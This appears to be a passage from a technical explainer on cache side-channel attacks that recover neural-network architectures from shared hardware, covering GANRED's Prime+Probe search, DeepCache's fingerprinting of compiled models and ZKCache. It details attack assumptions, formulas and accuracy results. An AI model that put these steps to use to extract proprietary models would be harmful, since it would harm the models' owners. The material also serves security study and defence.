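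Hu and colleagues trained a machine learning model to predict the sequence of layers from the sequence of measurements, instead of analyzing library code. They used the recovered architectures to build substitute models for making adversarial inputs. These inputs fooled the victim model 75.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% for inputs made with substitutes built without knowing the architecture.

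Physical access is realistic for products that people can buy. An attacker could take apart one car or camera and use the result against every other device with the same network. But attacks that need physical access cannot replace cache attacks in the cloud.

### When the two assumptions fail

A provider can remove shared memory by turning off page sharing. VMware's virtual machine software can merge identical memory pages, which saves memory when several machines run the same operating system or applications. After researchers showed that merging also leaks information, VMware restricted it by default to pages within a single virtual machine. VMware's *Security considerations and disallowing inter-Virtual Machine Transparent Page Sharing* describes the change as a precaution and the leak as impractical in real deployments. Administrators can still allow sharing between chosen machines through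 a setting called salting, which VMware's *Additional Transparent Page Sharing management capabilities and new default settings* describes.

In 2018, Yan and colleagues described merging as common in public clouds. In the published version of their paper, they cite VMware and write that most cloud providers disable merging for security, which makes Prime+Probe the more practical method. The Flush+Reload version of Cache Telepathy, DeepRecon, and the 2020 attack by Hong and colleagues would all fail between virtual machines on a cloud with merging disabled.

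Two users of the same operating system can also have separate copies of a library. Even a system that shares libraries by default does so only when both programs load the same file, and people often install machine-learning frameworks separately for each user or project. Unless the system merges identical pages, two users who each install TensorFlow in their own directory have separate copies in memory, so Flush+Reload fails.

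Code access is harder to take away. Researchers at the University of Maryland cite proprietary code as one reason attackers often cannot analyse the library, but Yan and colleagues attacked MKL, which is proprietary. They examined the compiled program to find the functions that copy and multiply blocks. To find the block sizes, they multiplied larger and larger matrices and noted when the number of loop iterations went up by one. Keeping the source code secret therefore protects little if anyone can download the library and run it.

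An attacker may be unable to get the victim's library at all, for instance because a company wrote it for its own servers. Having a different version of the library helps only partly. The functions may be in different places, and OpenBLAS uses different block sizes for processors with different caches, so an attacker who assumes the wrong block size will calculate the wrong layer. In either case the attacker can still measure the cache with Prime+Probe, but has no reliable way to work out the layers from the measurements.

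## How did GANRED recover architectures without shared memory or library code?

Prime+Probe gives an attacker a record of how busy a cache set was while the victim model ran. Yan and colleagues inferred layer sizes from such records using rules they had found in the library's code. *GANRED* (Liu and Srivastava, 2020) does not use these rules. Its attacker builds networks of known architecture, runs them on the same machine, and changes them until one produces the same record as the victim model.

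They presented the attack in November 2020 at a cloud security workshop, where it won the best paper award, according to the University of Maryland. Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Emerging Opportunities and Challenges in Hardware Security* (2020), describes the method, proofs and tests in full.

### What the attacker has and lacks

The attacker has:

- **A shared last-level cache.** Prime+Probe then works from any core of the victim's processor.
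- **The framework API.** The attacker can build and run networks as an ordinary user of the server.

The attacker lacks:

- **Queries to the victim model.** The owner may not allow outsiders to send inputs.
- **Library code.** It may be the property of whoever runs the server.
- **Shared memory.** The operating system may not let the two programs share a copy of the library.
- **Physical access.** The attacker cannot measure the processor's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

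The attacker also starts out knowing the sizes of the victim model's input and output, but not how many layers lie in between or which are convolutional and which are fully connected. They cannot send the model an input, so they have to wait until someone else uses it.

### Running the library instead of reading it

Yan and colleagues could work out the filter size in the previous section's VGG-16 layer only because they knew OpenBLAS's block size.

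A GANRED attacker never learns the block size. They build a layer with, for example, 128 input channels and 256 filters of 3 × 3, run it through the framework, and record its effect on the cache. The library divides the attacker's matrices the same way as the victim's, whatever its rules are, so if the two layers have the same settings, the two records should agree.

The attacker can fill the candidate model with random weights, because their values hardly affect memory use. The method requires only that an architecture leave nearly the same record every time and that this record differ from those of other architectures.

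### One cache set, watched from start to finish

The attacker watches a single cache set. It can be any set, since Liu found that each network in the study left almost the same pattern in every set of the last-level cache.

A likely reason is that a network reads and writes long, continuous arrays, which spread evenly over the sets. The weights of the VGG-16 layer fill 18,432 cache lines and its output fills 50,176. In a cache with 8,192 sets, about eight of these lines map to each set, including whichever one the attacker is watching.

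This makes Prime+Probe much easier to set up. Yan and colleagues had to watch the two sets that held particular instructions, whereas a GANRED attacker needs only one group of their own lines that fills any one set. The attacker still has to find that group by trial, but finding one group takes far less work than finding thousands.

The attacker probes the set at regular intervals and counts how many of their lines the victim has pushed out. Liu writes this count, for the *k*-th probe, as:

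y<sub>k</sub> = min(γ, number of times the victim accessed the set since the previous probe)

Here γ is the number of slots in the set, 16 on the test machine. If the victim accessed the set 5 times, the attacker counts 5 missing lines, but after 23 accesses the attacker counts only 16, because there were only 16 lines to push out. An attacker who probes too rarely therefore gets a long, uninformative row of 16s.

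The formula assumes that every access brings in a new line, that the cache always evicts the least recently used line, and that no other program touches the set. Real processors depart from the first two assumptions, but this matters little here because the attacker compares measurements that the processor distorts in the same way.

The counts y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on, up to the last probe, form the trace. Writing them to a separate array would take up space in the cache and disturb the trace, so Liu and Srivastava stored each count in the probed lines themselves. The timing also varies from run to run because the operating system switches between programs. To reduce this variation, they recorded each network 50 times and averaged the traces.

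### A generator and a discriminator that learn nothing

GANRED is named after generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces imitations, such as fake photographs, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. GANRED also has a generator and a discriminator, but neither is a neural network.

The generator is a procedure that builds a candidate model with chosen settings, runs it repeatedly and records its traces. The discriminator is a fixed formula. For each probe, it calculates the root-mean-square difference between a short stretch of the victim's average trace and the same stretch of the candidate's. Liu compares stretches because single probes are noisy. If the victim's counts are 6, 7 and 6 and the candidate's are 6, 9 and 6, the differences are 0, 2 and 0. Their squares average 1.33, and the square root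 of that is about 1.15.

The traces match at a probe if the difference there is below a threshold. The discriminator's useful output is the length of the match, the number of probes from the start of the run until the difference first exceeds the threshold. Liu gives no rule for choosing the threshold, but an attacker could measure one of their own networks twice and see how much the two traces differ.

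GANRED uses an exhaustive search, in which the attacker tries every permitted layer in turn and keeps the best, without training anything. The name has misled some readers. *InferNet* (2023), a paper on a related attack through graphics processors, wrongly describes GANRED as using a GAN to train a substitute model.

### Finding one layer at a time

A network's layers run in order, so the beginning of the victim's trace depends only on its first layers. This lets the attacker settle the first layer before considering the second:

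1. Take the victim's known input size as the input to the first layer.
2. For each permitted setting of the next layer, add that layer to the layers already found, run the resulting network and record its trace.
3. Measure how long the trace matches the victim's.
4. If the match is longer than the best so far, check that its length is plausible for a layer with these settings. If it is, keep the setting as the new best.
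5. After trying all the settings, fix the best one and return to step 2 for the following layer. Stop when the match covers the victim's whole trace.

Suppose the victim's first layer lasts 400 probes and its second lasts 900. A candidate with only the correct first layer matches the victim for about 400 probes. Then the candidate finishes and its cache set goes quiet, while the victim runs its second layer. Once the attacker adds the correct second layer, the match lasts about 1,300 probes.

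#### Why the longest match can be wrong

A third part, the validator, does the plausibility check in step 4. For example, a candidate for the first layer with twice as many filters as the victim's might match the victim's trace through that layer and, by chance, a short way into the second, say until probe 430. On length alone, it would beat the correct candidate, which stops matching at probe 400. But a layer with twice as many filters should run for about 800 probes, so the validator rejects this candidate because its match ended in the middle of the layer. Liu reports that GANRED could not find the correct architectures without this check.

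To predict how long a layer should run, the attacker times a range of layers on the same machine and fits a linear formula to the results. For a convolutional layer, the formula uses two quantities. One is the number of arithmetic operations:

operations = 2 × positions × (filter width)² × input channels × filters

The factor of 2 counts each multiplication and the addition that follows it. The VGG-16 layer has 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, so it takes 2 × 3,136 × 9 × 128 × 256, or about 1.85 billion, operations. If a pooling layer follows, the formula uses the number of positions before pooling, which is four times the number after.

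The other quantity is a theoretical number of cache misses. Liu assumes that when a filter moves one step, only the numbers newly beneath it cause misses, and adds misses for the first use of each input and weight. The estimate is crude because a processor fetches sixteen 4-byte numbers at a time, but it only has to be proportional to the real running time. In Liu's measurements, both quantities had a linearity score above 0.99 against running time, where 1 is a perfect straight line. For a fully connected layer, the number of operations is enough, because the layer uses each weight only once and the misses grow in proportion to the operations.

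#### How large the search is

Liu limits the search to settings that AlexNet, VGG and ResNet have in common. AlexNet is an influential image classifier from 2012.

| Setting | Permitted values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Filter width | 1 to 11 | 11 |
| Number of filters | Multiples of 64, up to 2,048 | 32 |
| Stride (pixels moved per step) | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Pooling after the convolution | Yes or no | 2 |
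| Outputs of a fully connected layer | Powers of 2 from 256 to 8,192 | 6 |

The first four rows give 11 × 32 × 2 × 2 = 1,408 possible convolutional layers. Adding the six fully connected ones makes 1,414 candidates per layer. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so an attacker who identifies them one at a time needs 16 × 1,414 = 22,624 trials. Testing whole networks instead would involve 1,414<sup>16</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>50</sup>, combinations. These totals are calculated from the stated limits, not measured.

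The layer-by-layer search makes GANRED feasible, but it still takes 22,624 trials. At 50 runs per trial, the attacker runs candidate models about 1.1 million times, which would take about 31 hours if runs averaged a tenth of a second. The victim model has to run only 50 times, and the attacker can run the candidates whenever the machine is free.

The number of trials in the attack grows linearly with the number of layers. Liu concludes that the attack time does too, but later trials take longer, because testing a setting for the sixteenth layer requires running the fifteen layers before it as well. If all layers took equally long, testing one setting at each of sixteen layers would take 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 layer runs instead of 16. The total time therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, so a network twice as deep takes about four times as long to attack, which is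 still manageable.

A more serious weakness is that the procedure never revisits a layer after choosing it. If the attacker chooses a wrong third layer, every candidate for the fourth layer contains the error, and the match may never extend much further. An attacker could keep the best few candidates at each layer instead of one, but this would take more trials.

### Why the right candidate should match

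Liu gives a mathematical argument that a correct partial candidate leaves the same trace as the victim until the candidate finishes. It rests on three assumptions:

- Layers run strictly one after another, so each finishes its memory accesses before the next one begins.
- The time between one access to the cache set and the next follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and identical layers have the same averages and spreads.
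- These gaps are independent, so a long gap does not make the next one more likely to be long.

Suppose that the candidate is identical to the victim's first two layers. The expected traces can then differ before the candidate's end only if the victim starts its third layer unusually early. The proof adds up the probabilities of such early accesses and finds an upper limit on the total. At time *t*, the expected numbers of accesses differ by less than:

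U(t) = Σ<sub>j</sub> √(S<sub>j</sub> ÷ 2π) × exp(−(T<sub>j</sub> − t)² ÷ 2S<sub>j</sub>)

The sum runs over the victim's accesses in the layers the candidate does not yet have. T<sub>j</sub> is the expected time of access *j*, and S<sub>j</sub> is the variance of that time. The exponential makes each term tiny unless *t* is close to T<sub>j</sub>. A second theorem extends the same limit to the counts the attacker observes at each probe.

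The limit is so small because random variations in the gaps between accesses largely cancel out. Suppose the gaps average 1,000 cycles, with a standard deviation of 200. After 10,000 accesses, about 10 million cycles have passed, but the standard deviation of the total is only 200 × √10,000 = 20,000 cycles. The chance that an access occurs at least 100,000 cycles (five standard deviations) early is less than one in a million. Any confusion between the layers is therefore confined to about the last 1% of the candidate's run. Liu calculated the limit for AlexNet and a candidate with its first two layers, also assuming a standard deviation of 20% of the average gap. Until shortly before the candidate's end, the limit was smaller than the smallest positive number that a computer's usual number format can hold.

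Independence is the weakest of the three assumptions. If another program slows the whole run by 2%, every gap gets longer and the variations no longer cancel. After 10,000 accesses, the victim would be 200,000 cycles late, ten times the standard deviation in the example. When the attacker averages 50 runs with different delays, the later parts of the trace blur.

The argument also shows only that a correct candidate should match, not that an incorrect one should fail to match. Liu acknowledges that two different architectures could in theory leave indistinguishable traces, but considers this unlikely because the traces are sensitive to the architecture. The claim that only one architecture matches therefore depends on experiments.

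### The test

Liu and Srivastava ran the victim model in TensorFlow on a Linux machine with an Intel i7-7700 processor. Liu calls the machine a server, but the i7-7700 is a four-core desktop chip. Its last-level cache has the same dimensions as the example in the first section, with 8 MB, 16 ways and 8,192 sets. The cache is inclusive, so the attacker did not have to deal with the snoop filter in Intel's newer server chips. The attacker logged in without administrator rights and could build networks from convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers.

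GANRED recovered the exact architecture of every victim model. *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* identifies these models as AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Each partial candidate's average trace followed the victim's trace until shortly before the candidate finished, as the theorems predict.

This result is more precise than that of Cache Telepathy, which left 16 candidates for VGG-16. The improvement is surprising because Prime+Probe samples more slowly than Flush+Reload. Liu suggests that GANRED's trace contains more information. Earlier attackers watched a few library functions, which account for a tiny part of a network's memory accesses, whereas a GANRED trace reflects everything the network reads and writes.

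The pooling layers of VGG-16 support this explanation. Yan and colleagues observed only matrix multiplications, so they could not tell a pooling layer from a filter that moves two pixels at a time, because both lead to multiplications of the same size. But pooling also reads the previous layer's output. When that output has 112 × 112 positions and 128 channels, it fills about 100,000 cache lines, or 12 per cache set. An attacker who watches the network's overall memory use might notice this.

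Liu presents exact recovery as new for cache attacks, compared with DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy. In 2020, Hong and colleagues also ended with a single correct architecture for each of their two victims, one of which had a much less conventional design. Unlike GANRED's attacker, they had access to shared memory and the library code.

#### Does AlexNet fit the search?

The AlexNet result is hard to reconcile with the limits of the search, which permits only filter counts that are multiples of 64 and strides of one or two. The first layer of the original AlexNet has 96 filters and a stride of four pixels, so a search within these limits could not have recovered it exactly. Either the victim was a modified AlexNet, or the actual search was wider than the one Liu describes.

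The VGG networks fit easily because all their filters are 3 × 3 with a stride of one, their convolutional layers have 64, 128, 256 or 512 filters, and their large fully connected layers have 4,096 outputs. The final layer usually has 1,000 outputs, which is not a power of 2, but the attacker knows the output size in advance. The clearest evidence for GANRED therefore comes from three closely related networks, and Liu gives no success rate over repeated attacks on any of them.

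#### Shortcuts

Liu names ResNet as one of the families that shaped the search but does not report a test on it. The procedure always adds each new layer after the last one, so it cannot represent ResNet's shortcuts. The list of settings also omits activation functions. Under the wider definition of architecture that Yan and colleagues use, GANRED would recover only part of a ResNet.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ZKCache* that shortcuts are a separate problem because the same sequence of layers can have different shortcuts, and a shortcut leaves very little trace of its own in the cache. They still recovered the layer types and all the connections of ResNet-18 in 83.3% of trials, using Prime+Probe without shared memory. A trial could count as a success even if some layers' settings were wrong.

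However, their victim was generating a zero-knowledge proof rather than running ordinary inference. Such a proof convinces a customer, without revealing the network, that a particular network produced an answer. One of the two proof systems they attacked runs the model twice for each proof, in two different forms, and they combined the evidence from both runs. They also studied that system's published source code to work out which architectures could have produced a given trace. Their result shows that cache contention can reveal shortcuts in some programs, but the attack relies on the kind of code analysis that GANRED avoids.

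### How realistic are the conditions?

Liu argues that GANRED is more realistic than earlier attacks because it requires fewer privileges. The comparison is fair, but the attack also depends on conditions other than privileges.

#### The attacker must be able to run the victim's library

GANRED runs the library instead of reading its code, so the attacker needs the same framework, version and kind of processor as the victim. A difference in any of them can change the trace that an identical layer produces.

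On an ordinary shared computer, a user who can run a library can usually read its files too. Yan and colleagues analysed MKL this way, without its source code. The attacker in Liu and Srivastava's test was logged in to a machine with TensorFlow on it and could probably have done the same. Liu and Srivastava chose to rule out code access, but their set-up did not enforce this. On such a machine, GANRED mainly saves the attacker the work of analysing the library.

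The difference matters more on a machine-learning platform that lets customers build and run networks but hides the underlying software. If the platform uses the same software for its customers' networks and its own models, a GANRED attacker can test candidates on a library they have never seen. If the victim runs a private installation in its own virtual machine, the attacker has to guess the framework and version, and each wrong guess could waste a full search of the first layer.

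How the owner runs the model also matters. Many services save time by processing several inputs in a batch, and a batch of eight requires eight times as much arithmetic as a single input. The owner may also split the work between several cores. GANRED doesn't search over batch sizes or numbers of cores, so the attacker would have to know them or try each possibility.

#### The true layer must be on the list

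A company that guards its architecture has probably designed something unusual, and the 1,414 candidates may not include an unusual layer. They also don't cover the small example network from the first section, with 8 and 16 filters.

The attacker can extend the list of candidates, and searching layer by layer limits how much the search time grows. Allowing every number of filters up to 2,048 would raise the candidates per layer from 1,414 to 90,118. At a tenth of a second per run, 16 layers would take more than 80 days instead of 31 hours. An attacker could shorten this by testing multiples of 64 first and then searching around the best match. The traces would also have to be precise enough to tell similar layers apart, since going from 256 filters to 257 changes the amount of work by only 0.4%.

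The list also has a single entry for the input size. Liu reasons that anyone who uses the model has to know what input size to supply and how to interpret the output. GANRED's attacker is not a user of the model, but a public service's documentation would normally give the input and output sizes. For an internal model, the attacker might have to guess the input size, and a wrong guess would spoil the recovery of the first layer and every layer after it.

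#### The victim must run often, and mostly alone

The attacker needs about 50 traces of the victim model and must align them before averaging. Liu measures time from the victim's start but does not explain how an attacker who sends no queries would recognise it. The start is easy to detect on a quiet machine because the cache set suddenly becomes busy. On a busy service, one request may begin before the previous one finishes, and the attacker would record a mixture of the two.

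Other programs are a problem for the same reason. The formula for the trace assumes that nothing else is likely to touch the set between two probes. Averaging 50 runs reduces random disturbances by a factor of about seven, the square root of 50, but it does not remove a steady background. If other programs add two accesses per probe while the victim runs, and none while the attacker later tests candidates, even the correct candidate's trace differs from the victim's by two at every probe. The attacker would have to test candidates under a similar load, or estimate the background and subtract it.

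Liu and Srivastava did not report testing GANRED with other users on the machine or in a commercial cloud. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues found that background activity on Google's Cloud Run greatly slowed even the preparation for Prime+Probe. GANRED needs less preparation than most such attacks because it can use any one cache set, but its later measurements are more demanding. An attacker looking for a familiar pattern can wait for a quiet moment, but GANRED needs the traces to match from the first probe to the last.

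Even on a quiet machine with the right framework, the comparison works only if a layer leaves the same trace in the attacker's network as in the victim's. Liu, Yuan and colleagues point out that the comparison fails when a compiler generates separate code for each network.

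## Does the attack still work when the model is compiled into its own program?

A deep-learning compiler turns a trained network into a standalone program, called a compiled model, that runs without a framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. Companies compile networks to make them faster. Liu, Yuan and colleagues say that Amazon and Meta do this for networks on Intel CPUs, and that PyTorch has used compilation techniques since version 2.0. They add that compilers matter less on graphics processors because the manufacturers already supply finely tuned libraries.

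Compilation also undermines the cache attacks described so far. GANRED did not need the victim's library code because the attacker ran candidate models on the same library, but a compiled model has no such library. Liu, Yuan and colleagues designed DeepCache for this situation, and in their tests it identified most, and in some cases all, of the layers of two compiled networks.

### What the compiler changes

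A framework's convolution function must handle layers of any size. A compiler gets the sizes in advance and generates separate code for each layer.

The compiler first looks for steps to merge, a technique called operator fusion. Without fusion, a program computes a whole convolution, stores the results, and reads them back to apply the activation function. A fused program applies the activation function to each result before storing it. *SIRIUS* (2023), a paper on whole-program optimisation of networks, lists better use of memory bandwidth among the gains from fusion.

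The compiler then rearranges the arithmetic inside each layer to suit the processor. Liu, Yuan and colleagues give the example of a convolution whose 256 filters, each 3 × 3, turn a 29 × 29 input with 128 channels into a 14 × 14 output. A simple program would compute one output number at a time and sweep through so much memory that it kept missing the cache. The compiler avoids this by splitting the work into blocks, as OpenBLAS does. Here it divides the filters into 8 groups of 32 and computes 7 neighbouring positions for one group together, so each block contains 7 × 32 = 224 numbers. The layer's 50,176 outputs make 224 blocks.

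Unlike OpenBLAS, whose block sizes are fixed, a deep-learning compiler chooses them for each layer, sometimes with the help of machine learning.

The last change is vectorisation, the use of instructions that perform the same operation on several numbers at once. In the example, 672 multiplications in the innermost loops take 168 instructions, because each instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers. These instructions work best on numbers stored next to each other, so the compiler also reorders the weights in memory. This makes the weights harder to steal, because an attacker who reads the raw bytes from memory cannot assign them to the right filters without knowing the new order.

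### Why the earlier attacks fail

The compiler puts all the code for the arithmetic into the finished program. Slides that the DeepCache team presented at Black Hat (2024) describe this program as standalone, with no libraries used during execution. Even a system that merges identical memory pages would find no second copy of this code to merge, so an attacker couldn't use Flush+Reload to monitor it. Cache Telepathy's rules for interpreting a trace also no longer apply, because Yan and colleagues based them on two known functions and a fixed block size, and a compiled model has neither.

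All this assumes that the attacker does not have the compiled program. Liu, Yuan and Wang (2022), in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, presented a tool that recovers the layers, their connections and sizes, and nearly identical weights from such a program. Compilation therefore gives little protection to a model that a company ships to its customers, and the cache attack matters when the program stays on a server.

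Compilation defeats GANRED because it can make the same layer leave different traces in two networks. Suppose the compiler uses groups of 32 filters for the example layer in the victim's network, but groups of 16 in a candidate model with different neighbouring layers. The candidate then does the same arithmetic in 448 blocks, each half as large as the victim's, so its trace is different.

Building the candidate one layer at a time makes it likely that the compiler will treat the same layer differently in the candidate and the victim. A candidate with only the victim's first two layers stops where the victim's network continues, so the compiler has different steps to fuse and may choose different blocks for the second layer. If it does, the correct candidate fails to match, and the search goes wrong before it reaches the third layer.

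Liu, Yuan and colleagues infer from the way compilers work that GANRED would fail on a compiled model, but they report no test of this. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists GANRED as applicable to any model. The objection is still convincing, because a single differently compiled layer ends GANRED's match. But compiled layers cannot vary too much from one network to another, because DeepCache can identify a victim's layers by comparing them with layers from other networks. DeepCache can tolerate more variation than GANRED because it compares each layer separately and looks for the most similar one instead of an exact match.

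### What DeepCache's attacker can do

DeepCache's attacker is a user with no administrator rights, no copy of the victim's program and no memory shared with it. They can start the compiled model whenever they like, with random noise as input. They also know which compiler the victim used. Liu, Yuan and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because cloud services advertise their compilers, most of which are open source.

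| | GANRED | DeepCache |
|---|---|---|
| Software the attacker must be able to run | The victim's framework | The victim's compiler |
| Who starts the victim model | Someone else | The attacker |
| Shared hardware | Last-level cache | Last-level cache, or a processor core |
| Preparation | Time a range of layers | Record hundreds of known layers and train two neural networks on the traces |
| Work after recording the victim | Thousands of trial runs on the victim's machine | A database search |

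The main assumption that DeepCache adds to GANRED's is that the attacker can start the model. A customer of a prediction service can do this, but someone spying on a company's internal model may not be able to. An attacker who starts each run also knows when it begins, which removes one of GANRED's difficulties. DeepCache does most of its work in advance, so the attacker needs much less time on the victim's machine.

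Liu, Yuan and colleagues tested DeepCache on both a core's private level-1 cache and the last-level cache. Their Intel i7-9700K runs only one thread per core, so an attacker could share a level-1 cache with the victim only by taking turns on the same core. The last-level attack is more realistic because it works from any core.

### From repeating loops to a known layer

A compiled model reads the inputs and weights for one block of output in a fixed order, then does almost the same for the next block. The cache therefore shows a repeating pattern, which in the example would ideally occur 224 times. Liu, Yuan and colleagues call the pattern LoopI, after the inner loops of the code, and the number of repetitions LoopO, after the outer loops. The compiler derives both from the architecture, not the trained weights, so together they can identify a layer.

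The attacker gets only a rough view of the pattern because probing is slow and noisy. Each probe records whether the victim used each monitored cache set, so a recording is a grid of zeros and ones with one row per probe and one column per set. No two recordings of the same layer match exactly.

#### Turning a pattern into a fingerprint

DeepCache uses contrastive learning to deal with the noise. The attacker trains a neural network, F, to turn a piece of a trace into a short list of numbers, for example 128, that serves as the layer's fingerprint. Training makes fingerprints similar when they come from the same layer and different when they come from different layers. F is built like a ResNet image classifier and treats the grid of zeros and ones as a picture. It trains on pieces cut at random from each trace, so it learns to recognise a pattern wherever the recording starts.

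The similarity of two fingerprints is their dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. From these similarities, DeepCache calculates the probability that a trace *x* came from layer *i*:

P(i | x) = exp(F(x<sub>i</sub>) · F(x)) ÷ Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(F(x<sub>k</sub>) · F(x))

Here x<sub>i</sub> is another recording of layer *i*, and the sum runs over all the layers in the current round of training. If three layers have dot products of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the first layer gets a probability of 94%. Training adjusts F to raise the probability of the right layer. Because noise differs between recordings of the same layer, F matches them more accurately by ignoring it.

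#### Counting the repetitions

A second neural network finds the points where one repetition ends and the next begins. It compresses each stretch of the trace into fewer numbers and tries to reconstruct the original from them. Most stretches lie inside a pattern, so the network learns to reconstruct those well but does badly on the boundaries, which are rare and look different. DeepCache treats each jump in the reconstruction error as a boundary and counts the repetitions.

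*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes this step as finding the boundaries between layers, but in DeepCache's design it finds those between repetitions inside one layer. Liu, Yuan and colleagues do not explain how the attacker first divides the trace of a whole run into layers.

#### Looking up the layer

The attacker prepares a database by compiling known networks and recording each layer. Each entry contains the layer's fingerprint and repetition count, along with its type, its settings and the order of its weights in memory. DeepCache compares each of the victim's layers with the entries and returns the most similar entry. The attacker can cover a new kind of layer by adding an entry, without retraining F.

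### How accurate it was

Liu, Yuan and colleagues collected 372 layers from 30 image classifiers in the ONNX Model Zoo, a public collection. They compiled the networks with TVM, an open-source compiler that Amazon uses, and with Glow, another compiler. They attacked VGG16 and ResNet18, which they kept out of the training data.

| Victim model and compiler | Layer types: level 1 | Last level | Settings: level 1 | Last level | Order of weights: level 1 | Last level |
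|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, TVM | 95.2% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 92.6% | 100% | 91.9% |
| VGG16, TVM | 88.2% | 100% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet18, Glow | 94.4% | 100% | 71.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 100% |
| VGG16, Glow | 81.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The networks have 21 and 23 layers, counting pooling, so getting one layer's type wrong lowers accuracy by about five percentage points. The attack sometimes recovers the settings more accurately than the types because several of its errors were in layers such as pooling, which have few settings or no weights.

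#### Why the last-level cache gave better results

Prime+Probe is slower and noisier on the last-level cache, so worse results would be expected there. Liu, Yuan and colleagues suggest that the results were not worse because this cache has more sets, which capture more information. This can only be part of the explanation, because they monitored just 64 of those sets, as many as the level-1 cache has.

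Their case study of a failure on the level-1 cache is more convincing. In one convolution compiled by Glow, a loop runs 512 times and reads two new cache lines each time. That is 1,024 lines, enough to fill the 512-line level-1 cache twice. An attacker whose probe takes thousands of cycles therefore finds that the victim has used nearly every set, whichever layer is running. A noise-free simulated trace was just as uninformative. Liu, Yuan and colleagues attribute 9 of the 12 errors in the level-1 test to this problem.

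The last-level cache holds 196,608 lines in 16,384 sets, so 1,024 lines can touch at most one set in sixteen. The sets they touch, and the timing, still differ from layer to layer. Glow's less efficient code was therefore hard to identify from the small cache and easy to identify from the large one. TVM's code usually stays within a small region of memory and left visible patterns in both caches. This may be why the last-level attack had no advantage on the TVM version of ResNet18, where it did slightly worse on the settings.

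### How far the results carry

DeepCache's database already contained the layers of VGG16 and ResNet18, even though both networks were kept out of the training data. DeepCache can only return layers that are in its database, so a score of 100% on the settings means that every layer of the victim was there. Deng and colleagues built a database from the same public collection for their attack on zero-knowledge proofs. They also left out both networks, and found that 92% to 97% of the victims' operations still had an exact match among the remaining models.

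The test therefore shows that DeepCache can recognise familiar layers in an unfamiliar network. DeepCache would not recover a layer with 100 filters unless the attacker had compiled and recorded one. The nearest recorded layer would be the wrong match, though a low similarity might warn the attacker. GANRED's list of permitted layers has the same weakness.

The evidence also comes from only two networks, both well-known image classifiers. Liu, Yuan and colleagues found that compilers break older language-processing layers, such as LSTMs, into fully connected ones, so they expect the method to work on LSTMs and similar layers too. They did not test it on a complete language model.

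The conditions of the test favoured the attacker in several ways:

- The last-level attack used 2-megabyte pages to find its eviction sets, and an attacker cannot count on having these in a cloud.
- The i7-9700K is a desktop chip. Park and colleagues note that attacks of this kind work less well on modern Intel server chips, whose last-level caches are not inclusive.
- Liu, Yuan and colleagues did not report a test with other customers' programs running.
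- The attacker had the right compiler, and the victim used its default optimisations. Park and colleagues warn that DeepCache becomes less effective when the implementation changes.

A new version of the compiler could therefore force the attacker to record the database again. This is more work than adding a single entry, but the attacker can do it on their own machine if it has the same kind of processor.

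### Recovering the connections between layers

DeepCache returns a list of layers but not the connections between them. Liu, Yuan and colleagues calculate that N layers can be arranged in N × 2<sup>N−1</sup> ways if shortcuts are possible. This gives about 22 million arrangements for the 21 layers of VGG16 and 96 million for the 23 layers of ResNet18.

Most of these arrangements are impossible because the layers' input and output sizes do not match. In one part of ResNet18, layer A turns a 56 × 56 picture with 64 channels into a 28 × 28 picture with 128. Layer B takes A's output and keeps its size. Layer C, which forms the shortcut, has the same input and output sizes as A, so it cannot take its input from A or B, whose outputs are the wrong size. Such checks leave only one of the 128 ways to wire this part. They leave 80 arrangements for the whole network and 16 for VGG16.

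These numbers are small enough for an attacker to try every arrangement. At the training price that Yan and colleagues assumed, testing all 80 would cost about $11,500. VGG16 should cost less, because an attacker would try the plain chain of layers first, which is its true arrangement. But the checks depend on correct sizes, so a single misidentified layer could rule out the true arrangement.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues propose correcting such mistakes partly by hand. A wrong answer often has a low similarity score, so the attacker can use the scores to identify doubtful layers. For each doubtful layer, the attacker looks further down the list of similar entries for one whose input and output fit the neighbouring layers, then checks whether the network as a whole makes sense. This fixed 8 of 11 errors in the level-1 test. The corrections require someone who knows how engineers usually design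 networks, and the accuracies in the table above do not include them.

#### Letting a program make the corrections

ZKCache (Deng et al., 2026), which shares three authors with DeepCache, automates this reasoning. Its program keeps several candidates for each layer and searches for the combination that best fits both the trace and the rules about sizes. It also learns to recognise the addition at the end of a ResNet shortcut as a separate operation. Since the two inputs to an addition must have the same dimensions, each addition the attacker finds limits where a shortcut can begin.

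This is how they recovered ResNet-18's shortcuts in most trials. They also measured how much each part of the method contributed, as an average over both networks and both proof systems:

| Evidence used | Correct types | Correct settings |
|---|---|---|
| How long each operation took | 58.2% | 36.4% |
| Learned fingerprints | 86.7% | 85.8% |
| Fingerprints and rules from the source code | 97.4% | 90.9% |
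| All of these and the fit between layers | 98.6% | 93.2% |

ZKCache also detects where each operation begins and ends, a step that is missing from the account of DeepCache. Giving it the true boundaries raised its accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points for operation types and 1.3 for their settings, so dividing the trace into layers was not a serious obstacle.

It is less clear that the method would recover the wiring of an ordinary compiled model. The rules from the source code made a large difference, and they describe proof software that processes each layer in a simple, regular order. Deng and colleagues say that fast inference software obscures the relation between a layer's dimensions and its memory use. They also tested under quiet conditions, on the same model of desktop processor as the DeepCache team, with its clock speed fixed and the attacker and victim on separate, fixed cores.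 The attacker had recorded the database on that machine.

### Optimised networks on graphics processors

Compilers cause similar problems for attacks on graphics processors. Mindgard, an AI security company, has proposed using TVM's optimisations to defend against attacks like DeepSniffer. Compiling a network changes its patterns of memory use without changing the network itself, and also makes it faster.

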